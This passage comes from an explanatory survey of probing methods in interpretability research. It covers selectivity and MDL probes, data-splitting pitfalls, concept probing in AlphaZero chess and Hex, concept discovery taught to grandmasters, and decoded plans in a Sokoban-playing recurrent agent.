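Selectivity is still a standard measure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as one, but it has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the task unnatural, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but its random label never changes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method was 74% accurate on random labels, so it looked like the least selective of the methods compared, although the study's other tests had pointed to the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to check for memorisation, but it doesn't prove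 that memorisation occurred.

### How hard the probe has to work

Using a smaller probe can limit memorisation. Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their non-linear probe from 1,000 units to a few dozen at most, and selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points while accuracy fell by only 0.1. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, didn't help. But researchers still have to choose the probe's size, and their choice can change the result.

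Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the probe's effort directly. Imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both use the same probe to predict the next label, a label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.1 costs 3.3. In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train a probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue:

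$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $x$ the hidden states, $y$ the labels, $t_i$ the number of labels sent after $i$ blocks, $S$ the number of blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. If the hidden state arranges the information simply, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total code length is short. If the probe has to memorise, the early blocks take many bits to send.

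On ELMo's word-representation layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Code length also separates trained from untrained networks. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained first layer and 95.7% with an untrained one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

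When an event is rare, the probe should be compared with a sender who knows only how often the event occurs. If attacks follow 2% of moments, that sender needs an average of 0.14 bits per label, so the probe has to need fewer than 0.14 bits rather than fewer than the one bit of a coin flip.

### Traps in the data

Splitting the data by frame instead of by game inflates a probe's score and can also bias the comparison between probes. It may favour probes on the hidden state over probes on the current observation, because a memory of the game so far makes individual games easier to recognise.

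Jung and colleagues kept each story on one side of the split. Similarly, the hidden states of all ten heroes in a game of Dota 2 self-play should stay on the same side. In chess, different games often share an opening, so the researcher should also remove duplicate positions. To estimate uncertainty, the researcher should resample whole games, because thousands of frames from one game amount to far fewer independent observations.

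Choosing a layer by its test score is a less visible leak. If someone tries 30 layers and reports the best test score, that score partly reflects luck. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer and the regularisation strength inside each training set before scoring the probe on untouched data. It repeats this over 50 splits.

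When events are rare, a few lucky hits can change an F1 score a lot, so tuning the threshold on the test games is especially likely to inflate it. Average precision needs no chosen threshold because it summarises precision across all of them, and a useless probe scores about the base rate. Jung and colleagues use average precision and drop moments with too few events left in the story. The last minute of a Dota 2 game raises the same problem, since no tower attack follows once the game is over. If those moments count as negatives, a probe can improve its score by recognising the end of a game.

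### How much credit the network earns

Suppose a researcher uses linear probes to predict whether a hero will attack a particular tower within 10 seconds, and whether it will begin an attack on that tower 30 to 60 seconds from now. The researcher splits the data by game and sets thresholds on separate validation games. The F1 scores in this example are invented.

| What the probe reads | Within 10 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds ahead |
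|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicts an attack) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Current observation | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Observations from the last minute | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Hidden state of an untrained network | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Hidden state of the trained network | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The trained network scores highest on the near attack, but that score is only 0.04 above the observation history's, so we can credit little of it to the network.

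The lower score of 0.52 is much better evidence. It is 0.46 above guessing, but only 0.30 above a probe on the current observation and 0.21 above a probe on the observation history. The untrained network scores no better than the history, so its random mixing doesn't explain the result. If shuffling the labels within each minute lowers the hidden-state probe's score to 0.12, the game clock doesn't explain it either.

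Now suppose a larger, non-linear probe on the observation history scores 0.43. The lead falls from 0.21 to 0.09, and the researcher should resample the test games to check that the remaining lead isn't noise. The 0.21 is still a fair measure of how much the network did to make the forecast linearly readable. But a modest predictor that watches the same games can work out most of the forecast for itself, so the forecast is weaker evidence of planning. The researcher should report both differences.

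### Situation, habit or plan

These controls all test whether the network or the probe did the computing. They don't show what the probe's forecast reflects. The tower may be so exposed that any competent player would attack it, or the agent may be acting from habit or following a plan. In any of these cases, a linear probe could predict the attack from the trained network's activations and beat every baseline in the table.

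Changing who plays can separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the agent. The researcher saves the game at the moment of the forecast, lets the original agent continue, then restores the same position and gives control to a different agent of similar strength. If the second agent has a memory, it should first receive the observations that led to the position. Both agents need several runs from each position because they choose actions randomly, according to the probabilities they assign. The opponents should stay the same.

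Suppose the probe forecasts an attack in 100 positions and the original agent goes on to attack in 80 of them. If the second agent attacks in 78 of the same 100, the probe has mostly found positions that favor attacking. If it attacks in only 30, much of the forecast reflected how the original agent plays. An observation probe trained on the original agent's games would also learn some of that agent's habits, so the researcher should run this comparison on both probes.

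Changing the player can't separate a habit from a plan, because both belong to the agent. One could instead change something that matters only to the result of the attack, for example by adding defenders behind the tower, and see whether the forecast changes. If it does, that would count against a crude habit, though training could also produce a habit that depends on the number of defenders.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count a future word that the model encodes as planned only if suppressing it early also changes the words leading up to it. When the small language model Gemma-2-2B finished a rhyming line with "habit", its internal features for that word affected the output only at the last step, so the researchers call this improvisation. By the same rule, the attack counts as planned only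 if suppressing the forecast of it changes the hero's walk as well as the attack itself.

Information that predicts the future may also be in the network because it serves some present purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish "pre-caching", where a network prepares information for later use, from "breadcrumbs", where information useful now is also useful later. To tell them apart, they trained models "myopically", blocking the training signal that would reward earlier steps for helping later ones. In an artificial task that required preparation, myopic training raised one measure of error from 0.016 to 0.97. Small language models seemed to rely mostly on breadcrumbs, while pre-caching mattered more in larger ones.

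The distinction is less clear for game agents, because reinforcement learning rewards an action for what follows it. A tower's low health can be a good reason to take the next step towards it and also a good predictor of the attack. A probe may therefore predict the attack from a hidden state that represents only the tower's health. How far ahead such information reaches also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that it faded after the first few words in text generated from a grammar but remained comparatively strong further ahead in path-finding, so a horizon measured in Dota 2 can't be assumed to hold in chess.

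A network may compute information at moments when that information isn't useful. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represents even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately. They traced this largely to the network's use of the same weights at every point in the game, so a computation that helps on some moves also runs on the others. Likewise, a forecast of a tower attack could be present during the walk because it is useful at some other time.

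### When the probe fails

A probe can also miss information that the network has and uses. For example, an agent trained by self-play might represent whether the next tower to fall will be its own or the enemy's, while a researcher labels the data by whether the northern team's tower falls next. Let $s$ be +1 when the agent plays for the north and −1 when it plays for the south, and let $m$ be +1 when its own tower will fall next and −1 when the enemy's will. The northern tower falls next exactly when $s \times m = 1$. If the four combinations are equally common, neither number predicts the label alone, and no weighted sum of the two does better than chance. A linear probe therefore fails, even though the hidden state contains the agent's forecast as a single number.

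The researcher could fix this by using a non-linear probe or by changing the label from "the northern tower" to "my tower". Changing the label is preferable, but someone has to think of the better label, and Belinkov points out that probing requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for. An agent might represent something like pressure on one side of the map, which nobody has labelled, rather than attacks on individual towers.

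Linear probes can miss information in invented cases, and apparently in real networks too. When Hewitt and Liang used probes to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on, the most accurate probes were non-linear, even after they had tuned all the probes for selectivity.

A failed linear probe shows only that the information isn't linearly readable where the researcher looked, and *Excess Separability* calls this weak evidence of absence. Two checks make a failed probe more informative. The researcher can confirm that the same procedure recovers something the network almost certainly represents, such as the hero's own position. The researcher can also train a large model without restriction to predict the label from the observations, a kind of upper bound that Belinkov describes, to estimate whether the event was predictable at all. If that model fails too, the agent may have had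 no forecast to find.

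## Testing whether AlphaZero knows the concepts of chess and Hex

The easiest probe labels to write describe the current state of the game. In 2018, Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag, a team game set in a 3D maze. They trained simple classifiers on the agents' hidden states to predict the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag or had recently seen its teammate. High accuracy shows that the agent keeps track of its situation, but it doesn't show expertise, because a complete beginner also knows when they are holding the flag.

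Researchers can ask harder questions about board games because players have already named many of the concepts that matter in a position. For example, nothing on a chessboard marks a king as unsafe, so a network has to compute that from the position. McGrath and colleagues looked for such concepts in a chess network, and at about the same time Lovering and colleagues looked for them in a Hex network.

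### Human concepts in a chess network

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, which scores features such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116, mostly for specific patterns such as a pawn pinned to its king.

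AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps and saved copies along the way. In many of these copies, they fitted a separate linear probe to every block for each concept, with a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights to zero. They left out the tree search, so the results describe only the network.

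The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They used the same positions for every copy of the network, so any change in a probe's score came from a change in the network. They removed duplicate positions but split the data by position rather than by game, so positions from the same game could end up in both the training and test sets. This probably did little harm, because the positions came from 100,000 games, an average of only one or two per game.

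For concepts with a range of values, the score is $r^2$, which is 1 if the probe predicts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. Plotting the scores by block and training step gives a grid for each concept. McGrath and colleagues point out that block 0, the raw input, and step 0, the untrained network, serve as baselines. Probes they trained on random labels scored zero everywhere.

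Early in training, the probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position. They began to improve noticeably after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps on they reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten blocks. For many other concepts, the probes began to improve rapidly at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, probe scores usually rose over the first ten blocks and then stayed level, so the later blocks may be choosing a move or computing things these concepts don't cover.

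Some concepts, including Stockfish's measures of threats and material imbalance, were easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read later. The network may use this information to compute something else and then drop it, or it may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last layer would have missed it. A few concepts were hard to predict from any block. Many of these involve pawns, and the penalty on the probe's weights may be part of the reason, since there are more pawns to track than pieces of any other type.

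### Signs of looking one move ahead

One of the 116 concepts is whether the opponent could give checkmate in a single move. The probes' predictions of this kept improving through the full depth of the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself computes at least one move ahead, without relying on the search.

They found another sign of it in the probes' mistakes. They looked at the positions where the block 10 probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore this because Stockfish's search plays such exchanges out before it evaluates. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to allow for the next capture. This was the first combination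 of concept, block and training step they examined, so they didn't pick it for its neat result.

Both findings show that the network represents what could happen on the next move, but not that this information affects the move it chooses. Researchers later tested for that effect in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

### Concepts and opening play

If the network uses what the probes find, its play should change when the concepts appear. McGrath and colleagues checked this in three ways. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's value estimate from a few concepts, to see which mattered at each stage. They tracked the probabilities the network gave to opening moves. They also gave Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, samples of 100 games between successive copies of the network. Before seeing the other results, he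 wrote down how the copies differed.

| Training steps | Concepts | Opening moves | Kramnik's view of the play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Stockfish's total score still hard to predict | All moves about equally likely | Crude grasp of what pieces are worth |
| 32,000 | Many concepts start to become readable; king safety, threats and mobility start to matter for the value estimate | Standard first moves spreading quickly | Sound on material, but overrates its own attacks |
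| 64,000 | Total score predicted with an $r^2$ above 0.75 | Standard replies established | Better on king safety and long-term sacrifices |
| 128,000 | Implied values of the pieces close to those in chess books | Slow refinement | Much better at judging which attacks will work |

The network's opening preferences changed abruptly during training. For the first 25,000 steps it had hardly any. By 60,000 steps, the combined probability of the four most common replies to White's king's-pawn opening had risen from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the change came when the network had learned enough about material and mobility to recognise a good opening.

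The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit many others. The copy from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the copy from 16,000, so almost anything related to playing chess well would have improved over the same period. The evidence would be stronger if AlphaZero also changed its openings late in training runs where it learned a concept late. But when McGrath and colleagues repeated the training, the concepts developed in much the same way, so there is little variation with which to test this.

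Separate training runs ended up with different openings. In the Ruy Lopez chess opening, Black has two main replies that experts now consider about equally good. Two of four trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply at least 85%. Networks that have learned the same concepts can apparently still favor different moves when the choice is close.

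### What McGrath and colleagues doubted

McGrath and colleagues list several problems with their method. The most basic is that no value of $r^2$ marks the point at which a network has a concept. They find a sharp rise in $r^2$ more convincing than a high value, but say this is an intuition.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Suppose the network has one number for each square, which is high if the enemy queen is there and can be captured. Together these numbers contain all the information, but a probe limited to a few of them will use the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest. Other concepts depend partly on judgment. Stockfish's threat score combines which threats exist with how much each one matters, so a probe could fail because the network represents the same threats but weighs them differently.

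A high score has the opposite problem, since the network may represent something that is only correlated with the concept. The usual remedy is to change the concept and keep everything else the same, but this is often impossible in chess. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the network's hidden state instead would avoid this, but McGrath and colleagues worried that it could put the network in a state it never reaches in normal play, and they didn't try it.

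### Nine patterns in Hex

Hex makes it easier to test whether an agent uses a concept. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to build a chain from top to bottom, White tries to build one from left to right, and pieces never move or leave the board. Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style agent that Jones had trained for the 9×9 board. The agent's network has eight layers of 512 units, and the agent runs a search of 64 nodes before each move. Playing as Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at this size. Black moves first and can always win with perfect play, so the agent must have made mistakes in the games it lost.

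They chose nine concepts from guides for human players, each of them a pattern of cells:

- Four patterns in the middle of the board (the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span) let a player connect their pieces whatever the opponent does.
- An edge pattern does the same for a piece and the edge of the board.
- Two patterns concern ladders, in which one player keeps threatening to connect to an edge and the other keeps blocking. In a bottleneck the defender holds out, and in an escape a piece further along lets the attacker through.
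- A dead cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, and a captured cell already belongs to one player in effect. Nobody should waste a move on either.

Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept, using about 2,000 to train the probes and 500 to test them. They made a board with the concept by placing the pattern somewhere on an empty board and scattering enemy pieces around it. For a board without the concept, they moved the pattern's pieces to random cells, so that a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces. They also made two versions of each concept. In the short-term version, the pattern connects to the edges of the board, so using it correctly wins the game. In the long-term version it doesn't connect to them, so it helps but doesn't by itself win the game.

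To measure selectivity, the Hex researchers kept the true labels and scrambled the boards, whereas Hewitt and Liang had used random labels. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, so a scrambled board contains the same information as the original, but its pattern no longer means anything in Hex. Most probes did clearly better on the real boards, by a slightly larger margin for short-term concepts than for long-term ones. The ladder patterns had low selectivity, perhaps because they occur along the edges and can take fewer forms, which makes them easy to recognise even after scrambling.

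Short-term concepts were easiest to read in the last layers and long-term ones in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. Short-term concepts may feed directly into the choice of move, or they may need more layers to compute because they depend on the whole board.

### Building a bridge test

The diagram shows an invented position on a 5×5 board for a behavioural test of the bridge. X is Black and O is White. Each cell touches its neighbours in the same row and the two nearest cells in each of the rows above and below.

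```
. . X . .
 . . X . .
  O a b O O
   . X . . .
    . X . . .
```

The bridge consists of the two X pieces directly above and below the cells marked a and b. Lovering and colleagues build such a test in stages:

1. They place the bridge at a random spot on the board.
2. They connect Black's two pieces to the top and bottom edges, and extend White's pieces from the left and right edges up to the gap.
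3. They add random pieces until each side has a number that could occur in a real game. In this example Black has four and White has three, which is correct after Black's fourth move, so it needs no extra pieces.
4. White plays a.

Black now has to play b, which completes the chain from top to bottom. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes b and wins. If White had started with b, Black would have to answer with a. Lovering and colleagues made 100 boards like this for each of the seven concepts that help a player connect, and specified the moves that a player who understood the concept would make.

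The tests must leave the agent no slower way to win, because its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly. In one position where the agent had a certain win, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. If a test allowed a slower win, an agent that understood the bridge might still fail by playing elsewhere. The agent did pass the tests less often when White wasn't threatening to win.

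The test for dead and captured cells checks which moves the agent avoids, because there is no correct move to look for. Lovering and colleagues had the agent play against itself from a board containing such a cell, and it passed if it never filled the cell.

### What the agent learned, and in what order

Lovering and colleagues ran the probes and the behavioural tests on 21 checkpoints, copies of the agent from different points in training. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connecting concepts to win. Most of the improvement came after about the halfway point. The full agent, which uses search, began passing the behavioural tests earlier than the network's policy did without search.

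For most concepts, results on the behavioural tests also began to improve before results from the probes did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the concepts first, and that the network learns them later as it trains to match the search's choices. The ladder concepts were an exception, since the probes detected them easily from early on.

But the search could pass the bridge test without any concept of a bridge, because it only has to try the winning reply once to find that it wins the game. A safer conclusion is that the search finds the moves that follow from the concept, and the network later learns to represent the pattern that makes them good.

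The order is also a little uncertain. Lovering and colleagues dated the first improvement on each measure to the checkpoint where that measure rose 5% above its starting value, but a 5% rise in tests passed isn't equivalent to a 5% rise in a probe's accuracy. The dates for the probes also average over short-term and long-term boards, while every behavioural test is short-term.

The policy started to give the correct move an unusually high score before it began to pass the tests. This early improvement must have come from something other than learning the layout of the board, which the network's design doesn't build in. To check this, Lovering and colleagues compared the weights that the first layer gives to each cell, and found that neighbouring cells began to have similar weights only about halfway through training.

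Dead and captured cells gave the weakest results. The probes were less accurate on them than on other concepts, and the final agent still wasted a move in about 25% of the tests. The agent may still have recognised that these cells were useless. Filling one doesn't change the result when the game is already won, so training didn't discourage it.

### How much the Hex tests show

The Hex study gives evidence that the agent represents the patterns and that it plays them correctly, but it doesn't connect the two findings. Lovering and colleagues say they did not test whether failing to recognise a concept on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board.

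They also point out that in all the positive tests, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent that knew only how to block such a chain might pass all of them. They reply that the agent did better on some concepts than on others, although they admit that the results were similar.

The bridge test also doesn't show whether the agent relies on its bridges before the opponent intrudes. A bridge is valuable because the player can move elsewhere until then, but the test begins after the intrusion, when any player who can spot a win in one move will pass. One could test this reliance with a position that has an intact bridge and one urgent move elsewhere, so that a player who stops to fill in the bridge loses.

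### Looking for concepts that have no name

McGrath and Lovering could only find concepts that people had already described. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They used the choices made by AlphaZero's search instead of labels.

When AlphaZero considers a position, its search produces a preferred line of play and other lines that it explored and rated lower. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference, and that the network stores it as a direction in its hidden state. They look for a list of weights $v$ that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

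$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the hidden states after $t$ moves of the preferred line and a rejected line, and $T$ is the length of the lines. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights keeps most of them at zero. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the method needs a rule to exclude that. For concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the inequality. To reduce noise, it compares the preferred line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves.

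To get positions that need advanced knowledge, the researchers used only those where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would score about 61% against the other.

Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for usefulness and novelty. To test usefulness, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the same direction separates the preferred line from a rejected one. They then chose an earlier copy of AlphaZero as a student, taking the latest one that agreed with the final network's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept's prototypes should help the student more than training on random positions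 from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's hidden states on positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games. They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero set than from the human set, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

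In the plotted examples, students needed only fifty passes through a small set of prototypes to reach a level that took AlphaZero at least 10,000 steps of self-play. But training on the prototypes also improved students on random positions more than training on random positions did. So part of the benefit was general, perhaps because the prototypes are good examples for learning chess.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether directions of this kind affect play. They used known strategic themes, with 100 puzzles for each, and pushed the network's hidden state slightly towards the direction for the theme. The network then solved more of the puzzles, especially when the direction separated positions with and without the concept well. This is evidence that the network uses the concepts in play, which the earlier chess and Hex studies lack. But people already knew these themes, and newly discovered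 directions may not all have the same effect.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Finally, Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn the new concepts. They recruited four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve puzzles made from the prototypes of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

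The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the number of puzzles each player solved, without saying which player is which:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
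| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept involves improving your pieces while provoking weaknesses that matter much later. In one puzzle on this concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move slightly weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards. On another concept, about giving up material for space, a player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle.

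Schut and colleagues tested 13 concepts. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because the net gain is 11 puzzles and any set of whole-number changes that fits these counts has a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so luck alone is not the most likely explanation. But the 13 results come from only four people, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

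The improvement may also have little to do with the particular concepts. Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions could teach a player to look for strange, slow moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. They controlled for this in the student networks by training some of them on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group of strong players could study AlphaZero's moves in random positions and then try the same final puzzles, which would show how much of the gain came from the concepts.

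## Changing a decoded plan in a Sokoban agent and watching it play

Schut and colleagues got AlphaZero's network to solve more puzzles by pushing its hidden state towards a known strategic theme. Because many different moves can fit one theme, this is a less strict test than an edit where researchers can predict exactly how the network's output should change.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made an edit of this kind to Othello-GPT, a small language model they trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict which moves are legal next without ever seeing a board. A small non-linear probe could still read the contents of each square from its hidden state, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes did badly, although *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of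 Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same network. To test whether the network uses this board information, Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden state until the probe's output showed a single disc with its colour changed. They repeated the adjustment in every later layer, because those layers would otherwise use unedited information. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they could compare the network's new predictions with the rules. The predictions shifted towards the moves that are legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that the network uses what the probe reads. But Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, whether good or bad, so there is little reason to expect it to contain a plan.

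### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Two groups have since made similar edits to agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game that seems to require planning. The player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 playing area. The agent gets rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

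Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the agent that both groups study. They call it a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory is an LSTM like OpenAI Five's, except that the numbers form a grid that matches the board. The usual version has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move:

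$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the memory after step $t$, $i_t$ is an encoding of the current board, and $f$ is one pass through the three layers. In each layer, a square's numbers depend on those of its immediate neighbours and on a summary of the whole board. Detailed information about a distant wall therefore has to travel square by square.

This design has no component that simulates the game or compares moves. Even so, after a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of the test levels, while an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues also released harder levels, chosen because trained agents had failed to solve them.

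They judged whether an agent plans by its behaviour. In their view, an agent that plans should handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and play better when it has more time to compute, and DRC did all three. To give it more time, they held the agent still at the start of a level while its network ran for extra steps, which later researchers call "thinking steps".

This behaviour suggests planning, but a large collection of habits might produce it too. Extra time would help any network that needs several passes to spread information across the board, whether or not it plans.

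### Two sets of definitions

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that an agent plans. It has to form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, it has to evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans have to influence what it does. They allow any way of predicting consequences, with or without a separate model of the game.

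Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separate a plan from the process that produces it:

- A *plan* is a sequence of future actions.
- A *causally represented plan* is one that a simple model, such as a linear probe, can extract from the network's current state, and that changes the agent's actions to match when a researcher edits it.
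- *Search* means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value.

They write the first half of the second definition as $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$, where $z_t$ is the network's current state, $m$ is the probe, $a_k$ is the agent's action at some later step $k$, and $s_k$ is the situation in the game at that step. The probe takes $s_k$ as an input because a network might store directions for each square, such as "from here, go left", and one can turn these into an action only by knowing where the agent will be standing.

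A causally represented plan can be decoded, and the agent uses it, but the plan could still come from habit. If it does, the agent doesn't meet Bush and colleagues' condition about evaluation.

### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square, since its memory has the same shape as the board. They gave every square two labels, one for the direction in which the agent will move when it next steps onto the square and one for the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never.

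Suppose one box remains. It is on the second square of a row, the agent is on the first, and the target is on the fourth. The agent will finish the level by pushing right twice:

| | Square 1 (agent) | Square 2 (box) | Square 3 | Square 4 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent next steps on | never | right | right | never |
| Box next pushed off | never | right | right | never |

After the first push, both labels on square 2 change to "never". The two rows match here because the agent pushes the box the whole way, but they differ wherever it walks without pushing. The labels depend on what the agent went on to do, so Bush and colleagues could fill them in only after each level was over.

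Their smallest probe has 160 weights and reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. A larger one has 1,440 weights and reads a 3×3 patch. They trained the probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. The table shows macro F1 for probes of the agent's final layer and for baseline probes that read the same squares of the observation.

| What the probe reads | Agent's path | Box pushes |
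|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Hidden state, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state, 3×3 patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline is very weak because its only input is what that square contains, such as a wall or a box, so it can't detect a target three squares to the right. Adding the neighbouring squares roughly doubles its score, and larger patches raise it further. A fairer comparison would give the baseline the whole board and a more flexible model, and a good Sokoban solver could presumably predict many of the pushes. Still, the table shows that the network gathers information from across the board and stores it in a simple form at the square it concerns, which makes the plan easier to edit.

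Probe scores also rose sharply early in the agent's training. This suggests that the network's design alone doesn't explain the scores, although a less trained agent's moves are harder to predict.

Bush and colleagues used the same approach to reject another guess, that the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of upcoming actions. They trained probes that read an entire layer and have 64 times as many weights as the one-square probe. These probes predicted the agent's action one to ten steps ahead only a little better than a baseline that used the observation. The agent could still hold such a list in a form that linear probes can't read, but the map is much easier to find.

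Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on the hardest levels. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure is recall, which ignores false positives, so the overall F1 of 86.4% is a safer summary.

Predicting that far ahead doesn't require memory either. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which keeps no memory between steps and so must work out the future pushes again from each new board. A probe on it predicted about 80% of box moves at the same distance.

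### Forecasts that improve with time

DRC has a memory, and its map improves as the network runs. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and applied the probes after each pass. Macro F1 rose over these passes for both labels in all three layers.

F1 here measures how well the map matches what the agent later does, so a bad plan that the agent follows would still score well. Bush and colleagues therefore also checked whether the extra passes lead to better decisions. They built levels where a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The obvious move, pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target, seals the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was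 ten, and three when it was 14.

In plotted examples, the decoded path starts at the far end of the corridor and grows back towards the entrance. When it reaches the entrance, the agent's planned first push changes. This looks like working backwards from a goal, but any network of this kind would show some delay with distance, because three passes through three layers can carry detailed information a distance of only about nine squares per move.

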